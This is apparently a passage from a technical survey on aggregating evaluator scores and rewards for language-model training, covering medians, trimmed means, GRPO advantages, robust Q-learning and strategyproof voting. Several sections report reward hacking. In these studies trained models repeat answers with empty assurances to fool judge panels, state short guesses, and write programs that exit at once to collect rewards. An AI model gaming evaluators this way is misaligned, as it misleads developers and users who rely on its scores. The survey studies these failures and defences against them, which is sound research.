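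*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to calculate how much true quality is lost when the reward is flawed. The amount lost depends on the exponential of the error divided by λ, which helps explain why quality can decline quickly once the penalty is weak. In the paper's experiments on summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n selection came close to the highest reward possible for a given distance from the original model, while three common training algorithms fell well short of it.

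Selection can be made less sensitive to small errors by picking responses at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, study a system that proposes N continuations at each step of writing and compares them in pairs. If it always takes the one with the highest score, errors just larger than half the gap between the top two can reverse the choice completely. If it draws at random from the pairwise ratings instead, errors of at most δ can shift no more than

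2(N − 1)L·δ/(T·s)

of the total probability to other continuations. L is the steepest slope of the function that turns a difference in scores into a rating. T is a temperature that makes the choice more random, and s reflects the two smallest uncertainties among the candidates.

With seven continuations, a logistic comparison function, and T and s both equal to 1, score errors of up to δ can shift at most 3δ of the probability. Errors of up to 0.1 can therefore shift at most 30%, but the limit is uninformative once errors exceed one third, because it is then above 100%. Drawing at random from the raw scores would also be stable, so the stability comes from the random choice rather than from the pairwise comparisons. A more random choice picks the best response less often, even when the scores are accurate. The method combines scores across candidates rather than across evaluators, so it cannot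 replace a rule such as the median.

### A panel that training still gamed

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or giving empty assurances that it had to be correct.

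The researchers then used a panel made up of the model itself and three models from other developers, which did not change during training. The reward was the mean of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy again improved at first and then fell. The model had learned forms of reasoning that most of the panel accepted even when the answer was wrong.

Averaging logarithms gives low probabilities more influence than an ordinary mean does. If three evaluators answer "Yes" with probability 0.99 and the fourth with probability 0.01, the ordinary mean is about 0.75, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of about 0.31. The system therefore learned to game a fairly cautious rule. The median, which the experiment did not include, would probably have failed too, because most of the evaluators accepted the wrong solutions.

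Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that very large ensembles have the same limit. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from some distribution, for example by repeating the training with new random seeds, and optimises a language model against their mean. As n grows, the true quality of the result approaches what training against the average reward of the whole distribution would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore solves the problem if the average reward is correct, but if that average is biased, adding reward models only brings the language model closer to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

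The median of n such reward models would instead approach the median of the distribution as n grows, so it helps if fewer than half of the possible reward models overrate a response. Retraining with new seeds does not make the models that overrate a response more likely to be a minority if the response uses a trick that the training data encourage.

In separate runs without the panel, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for some training problems. Doing this for 10% kept accuracy stable throughout the extended training. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

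## When the outlying score is the correct one

An evaluator with access to the correct answer may give a score far from the rest of the panel's, and a rule that discards extreme scores will then discard the most accurate one.

Sorted-weighted rules ignore which evaluator gave which score. This is safe only if the evaluators measure the same thing and there is no reason, before seeing the scores, to trust one evaluator more than another.

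### One evaluator that runs the code

Suppose seven evaluators score two programs out of 10. Six read the code and judge it by its appearance, while the seventh runs it. The first program is tidy but fails, so the six give it 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 8.5, 8.5 and 9.0, and the seventh gives it 1. The second is plain but works. It gets 6.0, 6.5, 6.5, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.5 from the six and 10 from the seventh.

| Rule | Program that fails | Program that works |
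|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.07 | 7.21 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 7.90 | 6.90 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 8.00 | 6.83 |
| Median | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The median and both trimmed means rank the broken program first. The mean ranks the two programs correctly by a narrow margin. The minimum does so by a wide margin because the score based on the best information happens to be the lowest for the broken program, but it still gives the working program only 6.

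Appearance can sway language-model judges in several ways. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines six possible biases, including those caused by comments that claim an expert wrote the code, comments that declare it correct, and needless complexity. Stronger judges are less susceptible to such problems but still have them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the strongest family of judges. Majority voting did not reliably help, because the judges' errors were not independent.

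Taking the minimum score fails when evaluators are too harsh. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. If seven such reviewers each independently rejected 20% of correct designs, taking the minimum would reject 79% of them. The judges studied by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues were too lenient, so a minority veto helped in that case.

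### Weighting evaluators by reliability

A developer who knows how accurate each evaluator is can use unequal weights. If the errors are independent, the most precise weighted mean gives each evaluator a weight proportional to 1/σ_i², where σ_i is the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose σ_i is 3 points for each of the six evaluators that judge by appearance and 0.5 for the seventh, which runs the code. The seventh then gets 86% of the weight, and the broken program scores 2.0. If the errors of the other six have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their average is only as precise as that of 1.2 independent evaluators. The best weight for the seventh then rises to 97%, and the score falls to 1.2.

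Measuring σ_i directly requires responses with known quality. *AGORA* describes a way to estimate reliability from the ratings alone, using a model from educational testing. The probability that evaluator i gives an item of quality θ a rating of at least k is

σ(α_i θ − β_ik),

where σ is the logistic function. The thresholds β_ik describe how strict the evaluator is. The reliability α_i describes how sharply its ratings respond to quality. Fitting the model alternates between two steps:

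1. Estimate each item's quality from the ratings, using the current values of α and β.
2. Re-estimate each evaluator's α and β, using the estimated qualities.

An evaluator's weight is roughly proportional to α_i² times a factor that is larger when the evaluator's thresholds are close to the item's quality. An evaluator that answers at random gets almost no weight. The method also uses correlations between criteria, so a summary's coherence ratings can help estimate its relevance.

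In the paper's experiments, random panels of five language models rated summaries, dialogue replies and translations. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings on the full datasets.

| Rule | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Median | 0.548 | 0.669 | 0.427 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.438 |
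| AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

The gain over the mean is consistent but small, and for translations the trimmed mean does almost as well. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others also beat the plain mean on all three datasets, so on ordinary rating tasks like these, the judge that disagrees tends to be the worse one. In the code example, the same procedure would drop the evaluator that runs the code.

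Learned weights can fail in the same way. The paper's simplified model treats each standardised score as r_iθ plus independent noise and gives evaluator i a weight proportional to r_i/(1 − r_i²). Suppose the six evaluators' scores correlate at 0.8 with appearance, the seventh's correlate at 0.95 with correctness, and appearance and correctness correlate at 0.3. Then any two of the six correlate at 0.64 with each other, and each correlates at 0.23 with the seventh.

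The model reproduces all these correlations exactly if θ is appearance, with r = 0.8 for the six evaluators and 0.285 for the seventh. The seventh, which runs the code, then gets 2.3% of the weight, compared with 14.3% in the plain mean. More data would not correct this, and a test of the model's fit would not detect it.

*AGORA* acknowledges that its scores inherit any bias that all judges share. In this example, a bias shared by six of the seven judges is enough to skew the score. The trust weights in the decentralised network had a similar weakness because they also measured reliability by agreement with the panel.

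### Separating quality from a shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, allow for several hidden influences on the scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as a preference for long answers. The version for numerical scores works as follows:

1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the evaluators' scores. An entry of zero means that two evaluators' scores are unrelated once the other scores are taken into account.
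2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, which describes direct links between pairs of evaluators, and a low-rank part, which describes hidden factors that affect many evaluators.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor as quality and treat the rest as confounders.
4. Weight the evaluators by how strongly their scores reflect the quality factor.

A second version, for pass/fail scores and preferences, sorts the evaluators into three nearly independent groups. It uses products of three scores, which contain information that pairwise correlations lack.

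With panels of small language models, the first version's average error was between 5% and 33% lower than the mean's on all six scoring datasets. The headline improvement of 26.8% is over majority voting on one dataset, where the improvement over the mean was 9%. For classification and preferences, one of the two versions was the most accurate method on five of six datasets, but the choice of version mattered. On one preference dataset, the first version was 54% accurate, the mean 63% and the second version 70%. Zhao and colleagues also used labelled validation data to choose the method's settings, so the results did not come from unlabelled scores alone.

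The method can isolate a bias that affects only a few evaluators. Zhao and colleagues added a program that scored answers by length. Its loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects an evaluator, were 0.10 on the quality factor and 0.74 on a separate factor. But two human raters had quality loadings of only 0.34, while several language models were above 0.7. This is a warning sign because the dataset's reference scores are averages of two human ratings.

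Step 3 fails if a bias affects the scores more strongly than quality does. In a simulation where most scores depended on a confounder, the first version's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. The second version stayed accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct groups and used a small labelled sample to identify the quality factor. In the code example, appearance would be the strongest shared factor. The paper suggests an alternative, which is to look for a factor that affects most evaluators about equally, but this would also pick appearance. A few human ratings could correct the choice if the raters ran the code.

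Neither method can detect an error that every evaluator shares. Afrin and Shihab proved that such an error is impossible to distinguish from quality using the scores alone.

### Rewards for different goals

Developers also combine signals that are meant to measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. A low score on one and a high score on the other can both be accurate.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that can respond to a prompt with a brief guess, a worked solution or something useless. Both rewards are pass/fail. The parameter η is the chance of earning both, and ρ is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it does not earn both.

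| Response | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Worked solution | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Useless response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let f(P, A) be the combined reward, where P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a brief one. The theorem requires three conditions:

- The rule is symmetric, so f(1, 0) = f(0, 1).
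- One success earns more than none, and two earn at least as much as one.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.

Training then drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the model did at the start. The reason is that guessing has the higher expected reward, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

For example, let η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and let f be the mean. A worked solution is correct 91% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.505, while a guess is correct 10% of the time and earns 0.55. Training therefore favors guessing, which lowers accuracy by 81 percentage points for an extra 0.045 of reward.

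The proof analyzes the average update of GRPO, a common training algorithm that uses the advantages (r_i − m)/s. It covers a single prompt, omits any penalty for moving away from the original model, and describes where training ends up, not how long it takes to get there. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, guessing took a million updates to reach 99%.

With two signals, the mean and the median are the same rule, and the theorem covers both. With three, two easy signals can determine the median regardless of correctness. If the rewards are for correctness, brevity and formatting, a short, well-formatted wrong answer has a median of 1.

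The theorem doesn't cover the minimum because the minimum gives no reward for a single success, so f(0, 1) = f(0, 0). In the model above, guesses and worked solutions both earn a minimum of 1 with probability η, so neither has an advantage. In practice, a long correct solution earns nothing under the minimum, while a short guess is occasionally right and earns full reward.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

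Li and colleagues tested these predictions by training language models on mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct final answer and the other for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, and the average response length for the larger of the two main models.

| Training reward | Pass@4, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@4, Qwen3-4B | Tokens, Qwen3-4B |
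|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gated rule | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 |

Both models learned to state a guess and stop when trained on the mean or the minimum of the scores. This failure could be hard to notice on the larger model, because its pass@4 still rose from 0.076 before training to 0.220. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so it probably hit the limit on many problems.

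Giving brevity a weight of only 10% did not help, partly because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are brief. The brief ones earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the brief responses an advantage of 1.73, the same as if brevity had a weight of 50%. On problems the model cannot yet solve, GRPO therefore trains it to be brief even if that makes its reasoning worse.

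The gated rule rewards brevity only if the answer is correct:

f(P, A) = P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

The experiments use λ = 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, training with this rule converges to worked solutions whenever λ and ρ are above 0 and η is below 1. On Qwen3-4B, the rule shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but lowered pass@4 by 5.3 percentage points.

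The problem also appeared in programming, where a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, faster than any correct program could run, led models to write programs that exit immediately. Under the mean, pass@4 fell to 0.000 for the smaller model and 0.108 for the larger one, while the gated rule kept it at 0.335 and 0.585.

Brevity lowered accuracy less in some other settings. A 30-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token limit reached 58% accuracy with the mean, 66% with the gated rule and 71% with correctness alone. On two Llama models, the minimum kept accuracy between 55% and 62%. The gated rule reached 66% and 63%, but correctness alone reached 77% on both.

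The gated rule depends on choosing the right signal as the gate, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. They train the model briefly on each signal alone and choose the one that changes the model's behaviour least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that exploiting a weak signal often requires behaviour that the original model almost never shows. This method chose correctness as the anchor in every test, but it could choose the wrong signal if the original model already exploited a weak one often. A developer who knows which goal matters most can choose the anchor directly.

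Gating also removes protection against errors in the anchor. If the tests accept a faulty program, no other evaluator can lower its reward to zero.

### What to check before discarding extremes

A developer can start by asking whether the evaluators would agree if they did their jobs perfectly. Seven judges of readability should agree with each other, but not necessarily with a program that runs tests. If the signals measure different things, the developer can combine similar signals with a robust rule, then combine the resulting groups with a gate. In the code example, the six appearance scores for the working program have a median of 6.75. With λ = 1, dividing this by 10 and using the test result as the gate gives the working program a reward of 0.84, while the broken program gets 0.

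Even evaluators that measure the same thing may have unequal information, so the developer also needs to know how often a lone dissenter is right. Suppose six evaluators agree and the seventh differs from them by D. Let p be the probability that the seventh is right, and assume that otherwise the six are right. Discarding the seventh score gives an expected squared error of pD². The mean moves D/7 towards the dissenter, so its expected squared error is

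(1 − p)(D/7)² + p(6D/7)².

Discarding the outlying score is better only if p is below 1/14, or about 7%. The best weight for that score is p. For a pass/fail verdict, where only the more likely answer matters, following the majority is better as long as p is below one half.

To estimate p, the developer needs to check responses on which one evaluator disagrees sharply with the rest. If the majority is right in all of 41 randomly chosen cases, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below 1/14. The developer needs to repeat the check during training, because if the model learns to fool six of the evaluators, the seventh is more likely to be right when it disagrees.

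## Robust averaging of reward samples inside learning algorithms

The methods so far combine several evaluators' scores for one response. Learning algorithms also average rewards internally, and some researchers have replaced those averages with robust ones. Robust averaging suits Q-learning much better than group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In Q-learning, an agent samples the reward for the same action in the same situation many times, so all honest samples have the same expected value. GRPO averages rewards across different responses to a prompt, and those responses may deserve very different rewards.

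### How corrupt rewards mislead Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the agent receives a reward r and reaches state s′, it changes the entry to

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where α is a step size and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Each update moves the entry a little towards the latest sample, so in the long run the table reflects the mean reward.

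Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that plain Q-learning's estimates can end up arbitrarily far from the true values. Suppose that in some state action L always pays 1, action R always pays −1, and both lead to equally good futures. An adversary corrupts 1% of each action's rewards, reporting −299 for L and +299 for R. The average reported reward is then 0.99 − 2.99 = −2 for L and +2 for R, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. Larger corrupt rewards would make the error larger.

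Clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 would work in this example, because the averages would be 0.98 and −0.98. But clipping requires a known range, and heavy-tailed uncorrupted rewards don't have one.

### Robust Q-learning step by step

The robust algorithm assumes that it can sample every combination of state and action once per round, and that the adversary has corrupted at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far. In each round, it does the following for every combination:

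1. Add the new reward to the history for that state and action.
2. Estimate the average reward from the whole history, using Lugosi and Mendelson's clipped mean.
3. If the estimate is larger in size than a threshold, reduce it to the threshold.
4. Use the result in place of r in the Q-learning update.

Step 3 is needed because the clipped mean is accurate only with high probability, and Q-learning spreads a bad estimate to the values of other states. The threshold starts at 2r̄, where r̄ is an upper bound on the absolute value of uncorrupted rewards. Once there is enough data, the threshold becomes r̄ plus the clipped mean's margin of error, so applying it rarely changes a good estimate.

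For ε below 1/16, the final error has one part that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds and a permanent part of order

r̄√ε/(1 − γ).

No entry in the correct table can exceed r̄/(1 − γ). Ignoring constants, 1% corruption therefore leaves a permanent error of up to a tenth of that limit, however extreme the corrupt rewards are.

This permanent error comes from noise in the uncorrupted rewards. Maity and Mitra point out that if an action always gives the same reward in a given state, as in the example with L and R, the plain median of the history equals that reward once most samples are uncorrupted.

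Earlier work studied corrupted rewards in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and its choices do not affect later situations. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme studied this setting in 2018, and several other groups followed. Like the guarantee for Q-learning, their guarantees include the usual error plus a term that depends on how much the attacker can corrupt.

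### Asynchronous and federated versions

A real agent sees only the reward for the action it takes. The asynchronous version by Maity and Mitra therefore waits until the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, and replaces any estimate beyond the threshold with zero. Its permanent error is of order √ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of time the agent spends on the least-visited state-action pair. A variant lets the threshold grow over time, so it doesn't require the size or variance of the rewards as inputs, but still requires an upper limit on ε.

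In one simulation, true average rewards were between 0 and 10, and corrupt rewards were 10,000 too low. Corrupting 0.1% of the samples lowers the average by 10 points, the width of the whole range. Plain Q-learning made large errors, while the robust version settled near the correct values. In another simulation, the adversary sometimes reported a huge positive reward when the agent walked off a cliff. The total reward during training could rise while the agent's behaviour got worse, so the researchers tested the learned behaviour in an uncorrupted copy of the environment.

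The factor 1/λ suggests that corruption does more damage where the agent has little data. But Maity and Mitra's lower bound on the unavoidable error, which is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) for honest noise with standard deviation σ, does not contain that factor. Maity and Mitra (2026) close this gap in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* by collecting a large batch of data before each update. Their new algorithm also tolerates false reports of which state the agent reached. The values of those states lie in a known range, so the algorithm can clip them to it, and the error from false reports is proportional to ε instead of √ε.

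In federated learning, several agents explore the same environment and send summaries to a server. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, assume that a fraction ε of the agents may send anything. Each honest agent averages its own samples before reporting, and the server then applies a trimmed mean to the reports. With N agents and T samples each, the error is roughly proportional to

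1/√(NT) + ε/√T.

Unlike in the single-agent case, the error from corruption disappears as T grows, because the honest reports move closer together and corrupt reports can't shift the result as far. With 10% of agents corrupt, the two terms are equal at about 100 agents, so adding agents beyond that helps little.

Averaging each judge's repeated scores before taking the median could also help a panel of erratic judges. Suppose each honest judge's scores for a response scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 10% of the judges are corrupt. The median of a large panel can be off by up to 0.14 points. If each judge first averages 25 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the maximum bias to 0.03. Averaging doesn't remove lasting differences between judges, such as one being stricter than another.

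All these algorithms need most of the samples to be uncorrupted, or most of the agents to be honest. They do not help if the reward function itself gives an action too much reward, as in the boat-racing game.

### How one extreme reward affects a whole group

GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage (r_i − m)/s, where r_i is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. One extreme reward changes m and s, and therefore every advantage in the group.

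*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how changing one reward affects the advantages in a group of G responses. Adding Δ to one reward moves the mean by Δ/G and, when Δ is large, makes the standard deviation grow in proportion to Δ. As Δ increases, the advantage of that response approaches √(G − 1), and all the other advantages approach −1/√(G − 1), so the differences between them vanish.

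Suppose five responses receive rewards of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a fault then changes the 4 to 100. The table shows the advantages before and after the fault. Its last two columns use robust methods described below.

| Original reward | Mean, before the fault | Mean, after | Median-centred, after | Bounded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (becomes 100) | −1.41 | 2.00 | 93 | 1.34 |
| 5 | −0.71 | −0.54 | −2 | −1.20 |
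| 6 | 0 | −0.51 | −1 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.41 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.94 |

With the mean, training now discourages the best response almost as strongly as the response that earned 5. A bounded scale only limits the damage. If the fault changes the 4 to 10 instead, the advantage of the response that earned 7 falls from 0.71 to −0.12.

### Centring on the median

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the group's mean reward with the median, mainly to improve training with small groups. In a small group, one high reward can raise the mean above the reward of a fairly good response, so training discourages that response. Kim counted how often an advantage had a different sign from the one calculated with 128 responses. These reversals were most common in groups of two or four, and the median reduced them. Deliberately reversing 5% of the signs lowered accuracy by about four percentage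 points.

The method works as follows:

1. Draw G + 1 responses, where G is even, so that the median is the reward of one of them.
2. Subtract the median from every reward.
3. Divide by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the rewards from their own median.
4. Leave out the median response, whose advantage is zero, and train on the other G.

The next table gives the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the third column, Kim drew an extra response, still used the mean, and then dropped the response with the smallest advantage.

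| Responses used | Mean | Mean with extra response | Median with extra response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92% | 79.68% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 80.36% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 83.25% | 84.60% |

Across five combinations of model and dataset, the median improved accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points with two responses, 2.2 to 2.7 with four, and 0 to 2.6 with eight. For the model in the table, it increased training time by about 16% with two responses and 7% with four.

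The comparison for two responses is somewhat unclear because one of Kim's tables lists three generated responses for the median method and another lists four, so the median may have had more data than the control. Kim also notes that all the tests used automatic checks of mathematical answers, and that the method may work differently with noisier reward models.

### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose one of five responses passes and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.4 gives the pass an advantage of 2 and each failure an advantage of −0.5. The median is 0, so with median centring each failure has an advantage of 0 and the model learns only from the pass. This happens whenever fewer than half the responses pass. When more than half pass, the median is 1 and the model learns only from the failures.

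The median absolute deviation is zero too, because more than half of the rewards equal the median. Kim's formula then divides by a small constant that prevents division by zero. If that constant is 0.0001, the pass has an advantage of 10,000. Many training programs rescale or cap their updates, so training may still work, but the advantage no longer reflects how much the rewards vary.

Reversed signs cannot explain an improvement on pass/fail rewards. In a group with both passes and failures, the mean is between 0 and 1, so every pass has a positive advantage and every failure a negative one. If all the responses in a small group pass or all fail, their advantages are zero, not reversed. Kim's runs on a second dataset, Math-500, used an accuracy reward with only two values, and the median still improved accuracy by up to 4.6 points.

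The extra response may account for some of that. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, a group of two responses contains both a right and a wrong answer 42% of the time, and a group of three does 63% of the time, so the larger group more often gives the model something to learn from. Kim tested this explanation only on GSM8K, where correct answers in a different format earned an intermediate reward. The extra response alone improved accuracy there by less than a point with two responses and reduced it with four or eight.

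An extreme reward in a group can also be the most useful one. On a hard problem, the model should learn from the only correct answer among nine. Median centring preserves that answer's advantage, but trimming or clipping the rewards could remove it. If a developer replaced the highest reward with the second-highest, all nine responses would receive 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

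### Bounded advantages

In the median-centred column of the earlier table, the corrupt response has an advantage of 93, so it could dominate the update. Li and colleagues prove that changing the centre does not solve this problem. If the divisor ignores the extreme reward, that response's advantage grows without limit as the reward grows. If the divisor grows enough to prevent this, the differences between the other responses' advantages vanish.

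In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) split a batch of rewards into blocks, calculate a robust average for each block and take the median of those averages as the centre. They subtract this centre from each reward but still divide by the ordinary standard deviation. In the example with five responses, a robust centre of 7 and a standard deviation of 37.4 would give the honest responses advantages between −0.05 and 0.03, so the model would learn almost nothing from them.

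The dual-channel method, from September 2026, also limits each reward's distance from the centre. If u is that distance, the method replaces it with

u/√(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ in size. It then divides by the root mean square of these bounded distances. The last column of the earlier table uses κ = 1 and, for simplicity, the median as the centre. The honest responses keep clearly different advantages, and the corrupt one no longer dominates. A smaller κ gives more protection but also reduces the difference between a good response and an excellent one.

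Li and colleagues tested the method on saved groups of 16 rewards by shifting one reward in each group. A shift of 16 standard deviations moved the mean by one standard deviation and the robust centre by 0.06. The other responses kept 3.5% of their original differences with ordinary advantages and 52% with bounded advantages.

They also trained two language models on mathematics problems. The new method had higher average accuracy than the standard one in all 20 comparisons. The gains averaged 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points when a program checked the answers, and 2.0 and 4.0 when a reward model scored them. Robust treatment of rewards explains only some of this improvement, because the method also limits the influence of individual words whose probability has changed unusually during training. In the setting where the researchers tested the two parts separately, bounding the advantages alone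 improved accuracy by 1.0 point, limiting the influence of words alone by 2.2, and both together by 4.0.

### Why a robust baseline does not stop gaming

In the earlier table, the corrupt response has the highest advantage under all three methods. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward in the group cannot change their order.

Centring rewards on the group's median does not change what the model learns to pursue, so it does not make the model maximise its median reward. Training adjusts the model by r − b times the gradient of the log-probability of each response, where r is the reward and b is the baseline, here the median. That gradient averages to zero over the model's own responses because the probabilities always sum to one. A baseline that does not depend on the response therefore affects how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction. The group's median depends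 slightly on each response, but calculating it from the other responses removes this dependence.

Suppose nine of ten responses deserve a reward of 6 and receive it, while the tenth uses a trick to get 10. The tenth response's reward is 3.6 points above the mean and 4 points above the median, so subtracting the median gives it a slightly larger advantage before scaling. Once most of the group uses the trick, the median becomes 10 and the remaining honest responses fall 4 points below it.

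Bounding the advantages limits how strongly a single group can reinforce the trick, but the trick can still spread over many updates. Li and colleagues say their method makes training less sensitive to isolated scoring errors but does not guarantee that the reward model is valid.

A robust rule can remove the trick's advantage only if it combines several evaluators' scores for the same response before the group comparison, and the trick fools no more evaluators than the rule can tolerate.

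## Evaluators and competitors who respond to the rule

Someone who knows the aggregation rule can choose which scores to corrupt and by how much. An evaluator may misreport to pull the result towards its own opinion, and a developer may pay to raise the scores of its own model. The choice of rule therefore affects both how much corruption occurs and how much damage it does.

### Why exaggeration pays under the mean

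*Aggregating Reputation Feedback* (Garcin, Faltings and Jurca, 2009) gives an example from online reviews. A product has five ratings that average 4, and a sixth rater thinks it deserves a 3. An honest 3 lowers the mean to 3.83, but a 1 lowers it to 3.5, so the rater can bring the mean closer to 3 by exaggerating.

In general, an evaluator who wants the mean of n scores to equal p should report

np − S,

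where S is the sum of the other scores, or the nearest value that the scale allows. In the running example, the six honest scores add up to 35.7. If the seventh evaluator thinks that the response deserves 6.5, reporting 6.5 gives a mean of 6.03, while reporting 9.8 gives exactly 6.5. A score near 10 can therefore come from an evaluator whose real opinion matches that of an honest colleague.

The other evaluators can exaggerate too. Suppose three evaluators want the mean to be 7, 8 and 9 respectively, and each keeps adjusting its score until nobody can gain by changing. The last two end up reporting 10, the maximum, and the first reports 1. The mean is then 7, whereas honest reports would have averaged 8.

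### Why it does not pay under the median

An evaluator has single-peaked preferences if it has one favourite result and likes other results less the further they lie from it on either side. A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. For a panel of odd size and single-peaked preferences, the median is strategyproof:

1. Fix the scores of the other n − 1 evaluators, and let L and U be the middle two, with L ≤ U.
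2. If the remaining evaluator reports a score between L and U, that score is the median. A lower report gives L, and a higher one gives U.
3. The evaluator can therefore obtain any result from L to U, and no other.
4. Reporting its favourite result p gives p if p lies in this range, and otherwise gives whichever end is nearer to p. No other report does better.

In the running example, L is 5.9 and U is 6.0. An evaluator that wants a result of 6.5 gets 6.0 whether it reports 6.5 or 10. It can tell that honest reporting is its best option without knowing the other scores.

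The usual median of an even-sized panel lacks this property. If four evaluators favour 4, 5, 6 and 8, the average of the middle two is 5.5, and the evaluator who wants 6 can get it by reporting 7. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores, as Garcin and colleagues do, removes the incentive to misreport.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes these rules as medians with "phantom voters". The designer adds n − 1 fixed scores to the n real ones and takes the median of them all. Moulin showed that these are the only strategyproof rules that treat all evaluators alike and never choose a result when everyone prefers another. Garcin and colleagues cite his theorem but call the median the only strategyproof rule.

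If all the phantoms are at the bottom of the scale, the result is the minimum. Moving one to the top gives the second-lowest score, and moving more gives higher order statistics. When everyone exaggerates, the mean also gives the same result as a median with phantoms. In the example with three evaluators, the result of 7 is the median of the scores 7, 8 and 9 and phantoms at 3.33 and 6.67.

Trimmed means are not strategyproof, although the possible gain is often small. Suppose the seventh evaluator in the running example wants the combined score to be 6.1. With k = 1, an honest report gives 5.98, while reporting 6.5 gives 6.06. The mode, or most common score, is not strategyproof either. If three raters choose 5 and two choose 3, a sixth who favours 1 can report 3 and create a tie. Garcin and colleagues' version of the rule breaks ties towards the lower score, so the result falls from 5 to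 3.

### Collusion and evaluators who want a high score

With single-peaked preferences, no group of evaluators can make all its members better off under the median by misreporting together. To raise the median above its honest value M, at least one member who favours M or less must report more than M, and that member prefers M to any higher result. The theorem does not cover bribes, which could make up for this loss.

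Preferences can also have two peaks. An evaluator may want a clear pass or a clear fail because a middling score creates extra work. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) allow any preferences and ask which manipulations a group could recognise without knowing how outsiders will vote. They call a misreport obvious if it improves the group's worst possible result, or its best possible one, for every member. When there are at least three possible scores and the number of evaluators, n, is odd, the median rules out obvious manipulation by groups of up to (n − 1)/2. That means three evaluators out of seven cannot obviously manipulate the median, but four can set it themselves.

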